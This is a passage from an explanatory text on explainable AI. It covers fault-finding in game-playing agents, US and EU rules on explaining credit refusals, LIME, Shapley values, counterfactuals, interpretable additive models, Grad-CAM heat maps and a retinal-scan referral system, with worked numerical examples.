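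DARPA kept the after-action review for autonomous systems but changed its purpose. The captain in Full Spectrum Command reviewed a mission to become a better commander, whereas DARPA's operator reviewed one to learn when to rely on the machine. The most useful thing an explanation could reveal was therefore a flaw in the machine's behaviour.

### Finding faults in a learned player

A team at Oregon State University tested explanations of learned agents in strategy games. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. In the first experiment, 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack, and tried to predict its choice before each of 14 decisions. Some saw a map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, some saw bars showing its estimates of the rewards from each choice, and others saw both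 or neither.

Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither. Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice.

The team then built an agent for a version of the game StarCraft II that predicted the results of its possible actions, searched through them as a branching tree, and could show users this tree. Of 22 students, 11 saw predictions of future states and 11 saw only the immediate options. The first group made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the second, and reported nine flaws, compared with four. But the first group had more material to comment on, which may account for some of the difference.

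Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of a decision. It shows which futures the agent considered and how it rated them, but it doesn't explain why the learned components produced those predictions and ratings. A user could see that the agent had predicted too few enemy marines, but not why.

The researchers also noticed that people didn't know how to work through the explanations, so they adapted the Army's review. Participants predicted what should happen next, watched the game, described what had happened, studied the explanation and suggested changes. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared people who followed this procedure with people who had only the explanations. All of them knew strategy games and were asked to find faults in the agent's reasoning.

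Participants who followed the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others, and were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. A larger share of their reports was also correct, although the higher number may partly reflect that the procedure keeps asking for comments. Both groups received the same explanations, so the improvement came from how people used them. The study covered only one agent in one game, and finding its faults is only part of deciding when to let it play.

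In later work, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual ways of scoring people's predictions of an AI system can give a misleading picture of their understanding. For example, counting correct answers gives no more credit for naming the agent's close second choice than for naming its worst option. *ReShap* (2026), a method for turning a learned agent's behaviour into a readable policy, uses a different prediction test. Participants receive the policy and a scene from an Atari game and work out what the agent would do. This tests whether they can apply the policy, but not whether they would notice a mistake in it. They also watch clips of the original agent and the readable version and rate how much they trust each, but these ratings can't show whether the trust is deserved.

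## Credit scoring: giving reasons for a black-box refusal

A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's record to estimate the risk that they won't repay. If the estimate is too high, the lender refuses. A refused applicant usually gets one letter, whereas a captain reviewing a mission in Full Spectrum Command could keep clicking on soldiers until the battle made sense. American and European law set different requirements for what the lender must explain.

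### What American lenders must write

In the United States, credit refusals fall under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it and is administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The written notice must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

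The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the letter has to mention it. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

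However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The letter may list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. Such a letter is like a MYCIN explanation that includes the facts but omits the rules applied to them.

Some lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score fell in a grey band and the officer refused after reviewing the file. The lender therefore has to record which stage led to the refusal. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it, but this list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal.

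In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on complex algorithms, which HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I* summarises. The first stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when a black-box model makes those reasons hard to identify. The second warned lenders not to rely on the bureau's sample checklist if none of its reasons was the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

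The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the duty in Regulation B, which makes no exception for complex models. The bureau amended the regulation again in April 2026, effective July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The main changes concern discrimination, and none of those listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* affects refusal notices.

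### What European law adds

For years European scholars argued about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) review the dispute in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*. Some scholars derived the right from the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Others warned that the right could be illusory, because companies could keep making poor automated decisions as long as they attached explanations, even ones nobody could use.

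The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her the information she was owed. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

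According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, so a printout of MYCIN's whole history tree probably wouldn't be enough either.

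Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the result of its actual profiling if that differed from the result it reported to the customer. The company can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

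Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the high-risk list.

It is hard to determine when an applicant can start relying on Article 86. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives the original date as August 2, 2026, and places the article in Chapter IX of the Act. The EU amended the timetable in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply to credit scoring and similar systems from December 2, 2027. On that description, the date for Article 86 did not change, so the article appears to be in force already. But the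 provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, so a refused applicant may find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

### Rules extracted from a network

Researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks in the 1990s, about two decades before the GDPR. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, a method that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a verdict.

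TREPAN builds a decision tree from a network's outputs, without using its weights. It runs examples through the network, records how each is classified, and chooses the test that best separates the classes. It then does the same for each branch. As the tree grows, fewer of the original examples reach each branch, so TREPAN generates new ones that resemble the data and runs those through the network as well. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which often approximates a network better than a single condition because the network's units add up evidence.

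In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003), Baesens, Setiono and colleagues tried TREPAN and two other rule-extraction methods on three sets of credit data. TREPAN and Neurorule produced rules whose accuracy compared well with that of ordinary decision trees and logistic regression, the standard statistical method for credit scoring. The researchers then turned the rules into tables that a loan officer could consult.

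A lender could replace the network with such rules, which would give it a readable model and make the network only a means of finding it. Or it could keep the network and use the rules to write refusal letters, which would make them a surrogate for the whole model. If this surrogate agreed with the network on 95 percent of applicants, it would give the opposite decision for the other one in 20, and any reasons taken from it would be wrong. Even where the two agree, the surrogate may have arrived at the decision through different reasoning, as the second program in REX could.

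Later methods avoid part of this problem by explaining one decision at a time.

### A lender small enough to check

Suppose a model uses two facts about an applicant, high debt and missed payments, and the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 0.35. These are its estimates for 40 applicants, with figures invented for illustration:

| Record | Applicants | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
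| Neither problem | 25 | 0.12 | Approve |
| High debt only | 7 | 0.20 | Approve |
| Missed payments only | 5 | 0.30 | Approve |
| Both | 3 | 0.70 | Refuse |

One of the three refused applicants wants to know why. In this example, the lender could send the table. But a real model may have hundreds of inputs, many of them numerical, and no table could list all the combinations. The next three methods don't need a table, only the ability to enter a record into the model and read the risk it predicts.

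### LIME: a simple model near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. It fits a surrogate near one input:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as it gets less like the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the model's outputs. The fit minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by its copy's weight.
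5. Report the numbers in that formula as the reasons.

With only two features there are four possible copies. Let the unaltered record have a weight of 1, a record with one change 1/2, and a record with both changes 1/3. (LIME normally uses an exponential function of distance.) The best-fitting formula is

risk = 0.28 × (high debt) + 0.38 × (missed payments)

where each bracket is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 otherwise. It gives this applicant a risk of 0.66, close to the model's 0.70, and ranks missed payments as the bigger reason. For someone with neither problem it gives 0 instead of 0.12, but an error there costs less because that record is furthest from the applicant's.

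The shares depend on the weights. If all four records count equally, the shares fall to 0.24 and 0.34. If the weight of the furthest record shrinks towards zero, they rise towards 0.40 and 0.50. Each pair is correct for some definition of "near", and nothing in the model determines which definition to use.

LIME also chooses its copies at random when there are too many to try, so two runs for the same applicant can produce different reasons. Das and Rad list stability among the properties an explanation should have, meaning the same input should get the same or a similar explanation each time. A lender can make the letter repeatable by fixing the random choices in advance, but this doesn't make it more accurate.

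### Shapley values: dividing up the risk

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied his solution to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP. The features take the place of the participants, and the amount to divide is the difference between this applicant's risk and the risk expected before anything is known about them.

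The calculation needs the expected risk for every set of known features. With neither feature known, this is the average over the 40 applicants, which is 0.20. With only high debt known, it is the average after setting every applicant's debt to high and leaving their payment records unchanged. Eight of the 40 have missed payments, so this average is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30. Ten of the 40 have high debt, so the expected risk with only missed payments known is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.40. With both known, the expected risk is 0.70.

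How much debt adds depends on whether it comes first or second. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders:

| Order | Added by debt | Added by missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two shares sum to 0.50, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Averaging also removes the dependence on order that affected MYCIN's running totals.

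Debt alone adds 0.10 to the risk, and missed payments alone add 0.20. Having both adds another 0.20, which the Shapley value splits equally between them, so the letter would not reveal that the combination was the problem.

For n features, the value of feature i is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in the set and v is the expected risk when those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

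Shapley proved that this is the only division with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, two features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes the result gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Calculating the shares can be slow because twenty features have more than a million possible sets, so SHAP programs usually work from a sample or, for models made of decision trees, use a faster exact method.

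Shapley's proof takes v as given, but v has more than one reasonable definition. The calculation above changed the applicants' debt and kept their payment records as they were. Another definition averages only over applicants who actually have high debt. This avoids improbable combinations of features, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that it can assign a share to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. An American lender could hardly put such a feature in its letter, since the reasons must be factors the system scored.

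### Compared with whom?

The starting value of 0.20 came from comparing the applicant with all 40 applicants. This comparison group is the baseline, and using a different group can change the reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB lets a lender choose the reasons for a low score by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. The lender may also use any method that gives substantially similar results to either comparison.

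In the example, the applicants who only just passed are the five with a risk of 0.30. All of them have missed payments and none has high debt. With neither feature known, the expected risk is now 0.30. Adding the applicant's missed payments leaves it at 0.30, because everyone in the group has them. Adding the high debt raises it to 0.70, whether debt is added before or after missed payments. The Shapley values are therefore 0.40 for debt and 0 for missed payments.

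So the first baseline makes missed payments the main reason, and the second makes debt the only reason. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this applicant is riskier than a typical applicant, while the second explains how they differ from people the lender narrowly accepted. The second is probably more useful to someone planning to reapply, but a letter based only on it wouldn't tell the applicant that missed payments mattered, even though the lender would have approved the loan without them.

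### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's record that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it as a way to inform people about automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for an altered record x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

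λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far the altered record is from the original, x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance is the sum of the changes to the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, so a $1,000 change in income doesn't count a thousand times as much as one extra year in a job.

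The refused applicant would have been approved with either of two counterfactual changes. Without the high debt, the risk would have been 0.30, and without the missed payments, 0.20. Only the first is useful advice, because people can pay off debts but can't undo a missed payment. The lender therefore has to specify for the counterfactual search which features an applicant can change, and in which direction.

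The lender can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered record. This makes it reliable about the output, though it doesn't describe the steps between input and output. It also fits the European court's suggestion that people could learn how different data would have affected the result. An American letter that listed only "debt" would help less, because the applicant wouldn't learn how much debt to pay off.

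The applicant can draw only limited conclusions from the explanation. The lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies. And a change that lowers the estimated risk won't necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay. If the model assigns higher risk to owners of old cars, buying a newer one might bring approval but leave the applicant with less money to repay the loan.

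### When the methods disagree

These are the reasons that the one small model has produced so far:

| Method | High debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Shapley values, against all applicants | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values, against those who just passed | 0.40 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Approval without it | Approval without it |

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on data that included German loan applications. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had seen such disagreements in their own work. People tended to settle them by rules of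 thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

A lender has more to gain than a researcher from choosing between explanation methods, because it could pick the one whose reasons look best in a refusal letter. Model builders can also design a model so that some of these methods give harmless-looking reasons instead of the real ones.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). An example with one feature, debt, shows the main idea. The baseline applicant owes nothing and has a risk of 0.20, while this applicant owes $10,000 and has a risk of 0.30. Any method whose shares add up to the difference in risk must give debt a share of 0.10. But two models can agree on both applicants and still differ on what happens if this applicant repays $1,000. The risk might fall to 0.28 in one model and rise to 0.33 in the other. Debt's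 share is 0.10 in both, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a small repayment will help.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to several features. For sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and any other method whose shares add up to the total and which treats sums of models consistently may predict how the output responds to small changes no better than random guessing. SHAP's shares alone can't rule out this failure on a particular credit model, though the theorem doesn't show that it occurs there.

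Their own remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test the model directly. To find out whether repaying $1,000 would help, one can enter the lower debt and see whether the estimated risk falls. This is close to what a counterfactual search does. A lender could also restrict its model so that a higher debt never lowers the estimated risk, which would exclude the second curve.

Another reply is that the methods disagree because they measure different things. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods, among them LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model but differ in the region of inputs they cover and the kind of error they minimise. None can be best for every region. On this view, a person should choose the region first and then the method. This is sound advice for an engineer, but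 an applicant can't choose either one and won't learn the region from a letter that lists four factors.

Evidence also suggests that the tools can be good enough for American refusal letters. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford tested several companies' tools on lending models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some reliably identified features that drove refusals, even for complex models, although no single tool did best at every task.

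Gyevnar and colleagues argue that it is hard to set a trustworthy standard for comparing explanations until someone defines which aspects matter, and for whom. In credit, the law defines some of this. The American rule requires the factors that counted most against the applicant. An attribution suits that requirement, but the rule allows two baselines, which can give different answers. The European ruling requires enough information to understand and contest the decision, which an attribution alone probably won't provide.

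### Rudin's alternative: no black box

Rudin argues that black boxes should not be used for decisions like these. She accepts that deep networks have an advantage on images and sound. But in credit and criminal justice, the data come as tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of late payments. When such data are well prepared, she argues, complicated and simple models often don't differ significantly in accuracy.

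She supports this with what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict almost equally well on the same data. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one readable model, so it is reasonable to look for one, though there is no guarantee that it exists in a given case. A large set may also contain two readable models that are equally accurate but refuse different people or give different reasons, and a lender couldn't use accuracy to choose between them.

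She also argues that a lender that explains a black box with a separate program has two systems to check, and an error in either could produce a strange refusal letter. With a readable model, staff can see and fix errors in the data or the logic, so readability may even improve accuracy.

### The FICO challenge

The best-known test of this argument in lending came in 2018, when FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, held a public contest with Google and several universities. FICO supplied anonymised records of people who had applied for home equity lines of credit, loans secured on a house. Entrants had to predict whether each person would repay over two years and explain their predictions.

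Rudin and her colleagues chose to build an interpretable model instead of a black box. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes their entry. They sorted FICO's 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and use of available credit. A small model turned each group into a risk score, and a final model combined the ten scores. The result resembles a neural network with ten hidden units, except that every unit has a name and a person can look up what went into it. The team reports that it was as accurate as other neural networks.

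The entry won a special recognition award from FICO. The main prize went to a team at IBM Research for a method that learns short if-then rules, which are also readable. These results are evidence against the assumption that lending needs black boxes, but they come from one dataset. FICO's experts had already prepared its features, which favours simple models.

### Additive models

Many readable models for tables are generalised additive models. They compute a score as a sum with one term per feature:

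score = constant + f1(debt) + f2(missed payments) + f3(income) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to the training data, and a person can look at it on a graph. A feature's contribution to an applicant's score is the height of its curve at the applicant's value. No separate explainer has to estimate the contributions, and the order of adding them makes no difference.

In the small example, the two problems were much worse together than separately, and a model that calculates risk by adding one term for each problem cannot reproduce that. Newer additive models therefore allow a limited number of terms for pairs of features, which people can inspect as coloured grids. The explanation can then include the combination as a reason, whereas the Shapley value divided its effect equally between the two problems.

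*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) tested such a model on patients with pneumonia. The measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that averages many decision trees. The curves also showed a dangerous pattern, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. A doctor could see this and remove the asthma term.

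Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), who develop a widely used additive model called the explainable boosting machine, compared it with other models in *InterpretML*. XGBoost is a popular black box that adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. These are two of their AUC results:

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable boosting machine |
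|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Detecting credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The readable model equals the best black box on both tasks. The comparison comes from its own developers, so it needs independent support.

Even with an additive model, a lender has to choose a comparison group before it can tell an applicant which contribution was the main reason for the refusal. A model that specialists can read may still be unclear to the applicant. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that the weights of even a simple linear model will probably mean nothing to a layperson until they are put into words.

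### How much accuracy a lender gives up

Independent support came in 2025 from *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, in which Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

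The case for black boxes is that a readable model may match them on most datasets and still be less accurate on a particular lender's data. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and got the best results by combining many different models. Such a combination is about as unreadable as a model can be. Even a slight improvement in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a bank with millions of customers. It can matter to applicants too, since a more accurate model refuses fewer people who would have repaid.

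Black-box models for data in tables have also improved. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN made better classifications in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

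*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets, including the explainable boosting machine. Boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks matched them when given enough computing time, and pretrained models like TabPFN did especially well on small datasets. Combining different models gave the best results. This fits with what Kruschel and colleagues found, because an additive model can perform as well as ordinary boosted trees even if a large combination of models does somewhat better than both.

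Most lenders would probably lose little accuracy by using a readable model, but the loss isn't always zero, and a general benchmark can't show how large it would be for a particular bank's customers. Rudin proposes a rule that would reveal it. The strict form would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performed as well. The milder form would require any organisation that introduced a black box to also report the accuracy of the best readable model it could build. A bank could then still choose the black box, but a regulator would know how much accuracy the bank had gained by using a model whose reasons it can only estimate.

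## Medical images: heat maps and readable intermediate steps

A neural network receives a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Even a small image, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has 50,176 of them, and no single pixel is a medical reason for a diagnosis. If the patient stands two centimetres further to the left, the same pneumonia shows up in different pixels.

Earlier designs needed inputs that already meant something to people. MYCIN could reason about a gram-negative rod because a person had looked through the microscope and typed in the stain and the shape. A lender's model starts with columns such as debt and missed payments. An X-ray starts as pixels, which mean little individually. An additive model of one could have 50,176 curves, one per pixel, and none would help a doctor, although each would be easy to read. Shapley values would likewise divide the diagnosis into 50,176 tiny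 shares.

Most developers therefore mark the parts of the image that influenced the network. Others make the network produce a readable intermediate result, such as a map of tissues. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Attribution methods, which usually produce heat maps, appeared in 37 of the studies, and explanations based on named medical concepts appeared in six.

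### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each region of an image according to how much it influenced the network's output. The most common method in the review was Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Filters in later layers respond to larger patterns, such as parts of an object, so Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer.

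Suppose the network gives "pneumonia" a score y. Grad-CAM first works out how fast y would change if the value in each cell of each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of map k gives a weight for that map:

αk = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i, j)

where Ak(i, j) is the value in row i and column j. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

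heat map = max(0, Σ αk × Ak)

In an example with invented numbers, two maps have four cells each. The gradients for the first map are −0.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map has a weight of −0.2, so its pattern counts against pneumonia.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
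| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The maps are [1, 0; 0, 2] and [0, 3; 1, 0], where a semicolon separates the rows, and the heat map is [0.5, 0; 0, 1.0].

This arithmetic discards evidence against pneumonia. The strongest response in either map, the 3 at top right, counted against the diagnosis, but on the heat map that cell looks the same as one where no filter responded. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because in ordinary photographs those areas probably belong to another object, and the maps located objects better without them. But a doctor choosing between two diagnoses may well want to see the evidence against one of them.

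Averaging the gradients can also mislead. In the top-left cell, the first map's gradient is −0.2, so a little more of its pattern there would lower the pneumonia score. The heat map still marks that cell as support for pneumonia because the map's average gradient is positive.

The result is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last layer's grid is 14 by 14. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell therefore covers a block 16 pixels across, which can contain a whole small nodule.

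Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", whereas an older method, Guided Backpropagation, produces nearly identical pictures for both. This matters for X-rays, which often show several findings at once. Selvaraju and colleagues also found in tests that Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

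### Does the heat map depend on the network?

A heat map might fall convincingly on the bird in a photograph regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and made a new heat map at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. That network could do no better than guess on new images. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

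Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which measure how much changing each pixel would affect the score, both passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their pictures stayed the same even after the researchers had randomised every layer, so the pictures could not help an engineer find a fault in the network.

With methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, the outline of the bird was still visible after many layers had become random, although the positive and negative signs no longer matched the original. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0, 0 and 1, and the trained gradients are 5, −3 and 2. The products are 0, 0 and 2. With random gradients of −4, 1 and −7, they become 0, 0 and −7. Black pixels have a value of zero, so their products are always zero, and only the third pixel is nonzero in both cases. A viewer could easily mistake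 the shape of the input for the network's reasoning.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a neural network. Its images closely resembled those from some saliency methods.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a response to these tests, shows that the results of the first test depend on the images and the task. In a picture of one object, any method has only one thing to highlight. When the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A failure may therefore partly reflect the choice of test images. Passing does not prove that a heat map is accurate either, since the map can change with the weights and still misdescribe what the network did.

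A more direct test is to cover the highlighted region and measure how far the model's confidence drops. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) recommends this as a measure of faithfulness, along with checks that small changes to the image don't alter the map. But confidence may drop only because an X-ray with a grey square over one lung is unlike anything in the training data.

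### Heat maps compared with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heat-map methods on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images, and their outlines served as the correct answers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely human experts agree. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the areas above a brightness threshold.

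They scored the outlines in two ways. Overlap is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a heat map covers 40 squares, the radiologist's outline covers 20, and they share 10, the overlap is 10/50 = 0.2. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the brightest point of the heat map, or the single point a radiologist chose, lies inside the correct outline.

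Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but worse than the second group of radiologists. On average, its overlap was 24.0 percent lower than theirs in the 2022 journal version (26.6 percent in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower in the preprint. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Its overlap was 76.2 percent lower for lung lesions, but it did 56.1 percent better than the radiologists on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

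The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very accurately, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the heat map lay on the device in only 36 percent of cases. Either the network was using something else in the image or Grad-CAM was marking the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't determine which.

That uncertainty affects how to read all the scores. If a network based its diagnosis on a label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heat map would highlight that corner and score badly. Agreement with radiologists measures plausibility, and a low score may be the first sign that something is wrong with the network.

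### A correct location is not yet a reason

Suppose a network has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Its heat map would be bright on the correct side of the chest, close to where a radiologist would point. This might reassure a doctor, but the network would miss a collapsed lung in a patient who had no drain yet. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) warns more generally that heat maps may highlight regions that correlate with the label but contain no valid evidence of disease.

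Even without such a shortcut, knowing where the network responded gives a doctor only a small part of what they need. If a heat map shows a bright patch over the lower lung, the network could have responded to density, texture or the shape of an edge. The same patch might accompany a diagnosis of pneumonia or of a tumour. A radiologist who pointed to that spot would normally also name what was there, such as a mass with an irregular border, and a colleague could then disagree with the description.

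### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

Researchers at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that does name what is in the image. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which uses three-dimensional scans of the retina made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), a technique that resembles ultrasound but uses near-infrared light. The system recommends whether the patient should see a specialist urgently, semi-urgently or routinely, or only be observed for now.

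The system divides the work between two networks. The first assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include layers of the retina, signs of disease such as fluid, and flaws in the image. The second uses the resulting tissue map, without the raw scan, to produce the diagnoses and the referral, so a doctor can inspect its entire input.

To train the first network, people marked tissues by hand on 877 scans. They marked only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, about as much work as marking 21 scans completely. The researchers trained the second network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, and they knew the correct referral for each scan.

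The test covered 997 other patients. De Fauw and colleagues used the patients' later medical records to establish the right referral, then compared the system with four retina specialists and four optometrists. From the scan alone, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5 percent of cases. The two best specialists were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 percent, and their difference from the system could be due to chance. The other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them performed about as well as the system. The system never sent a patient who needed urgent care to observation only.

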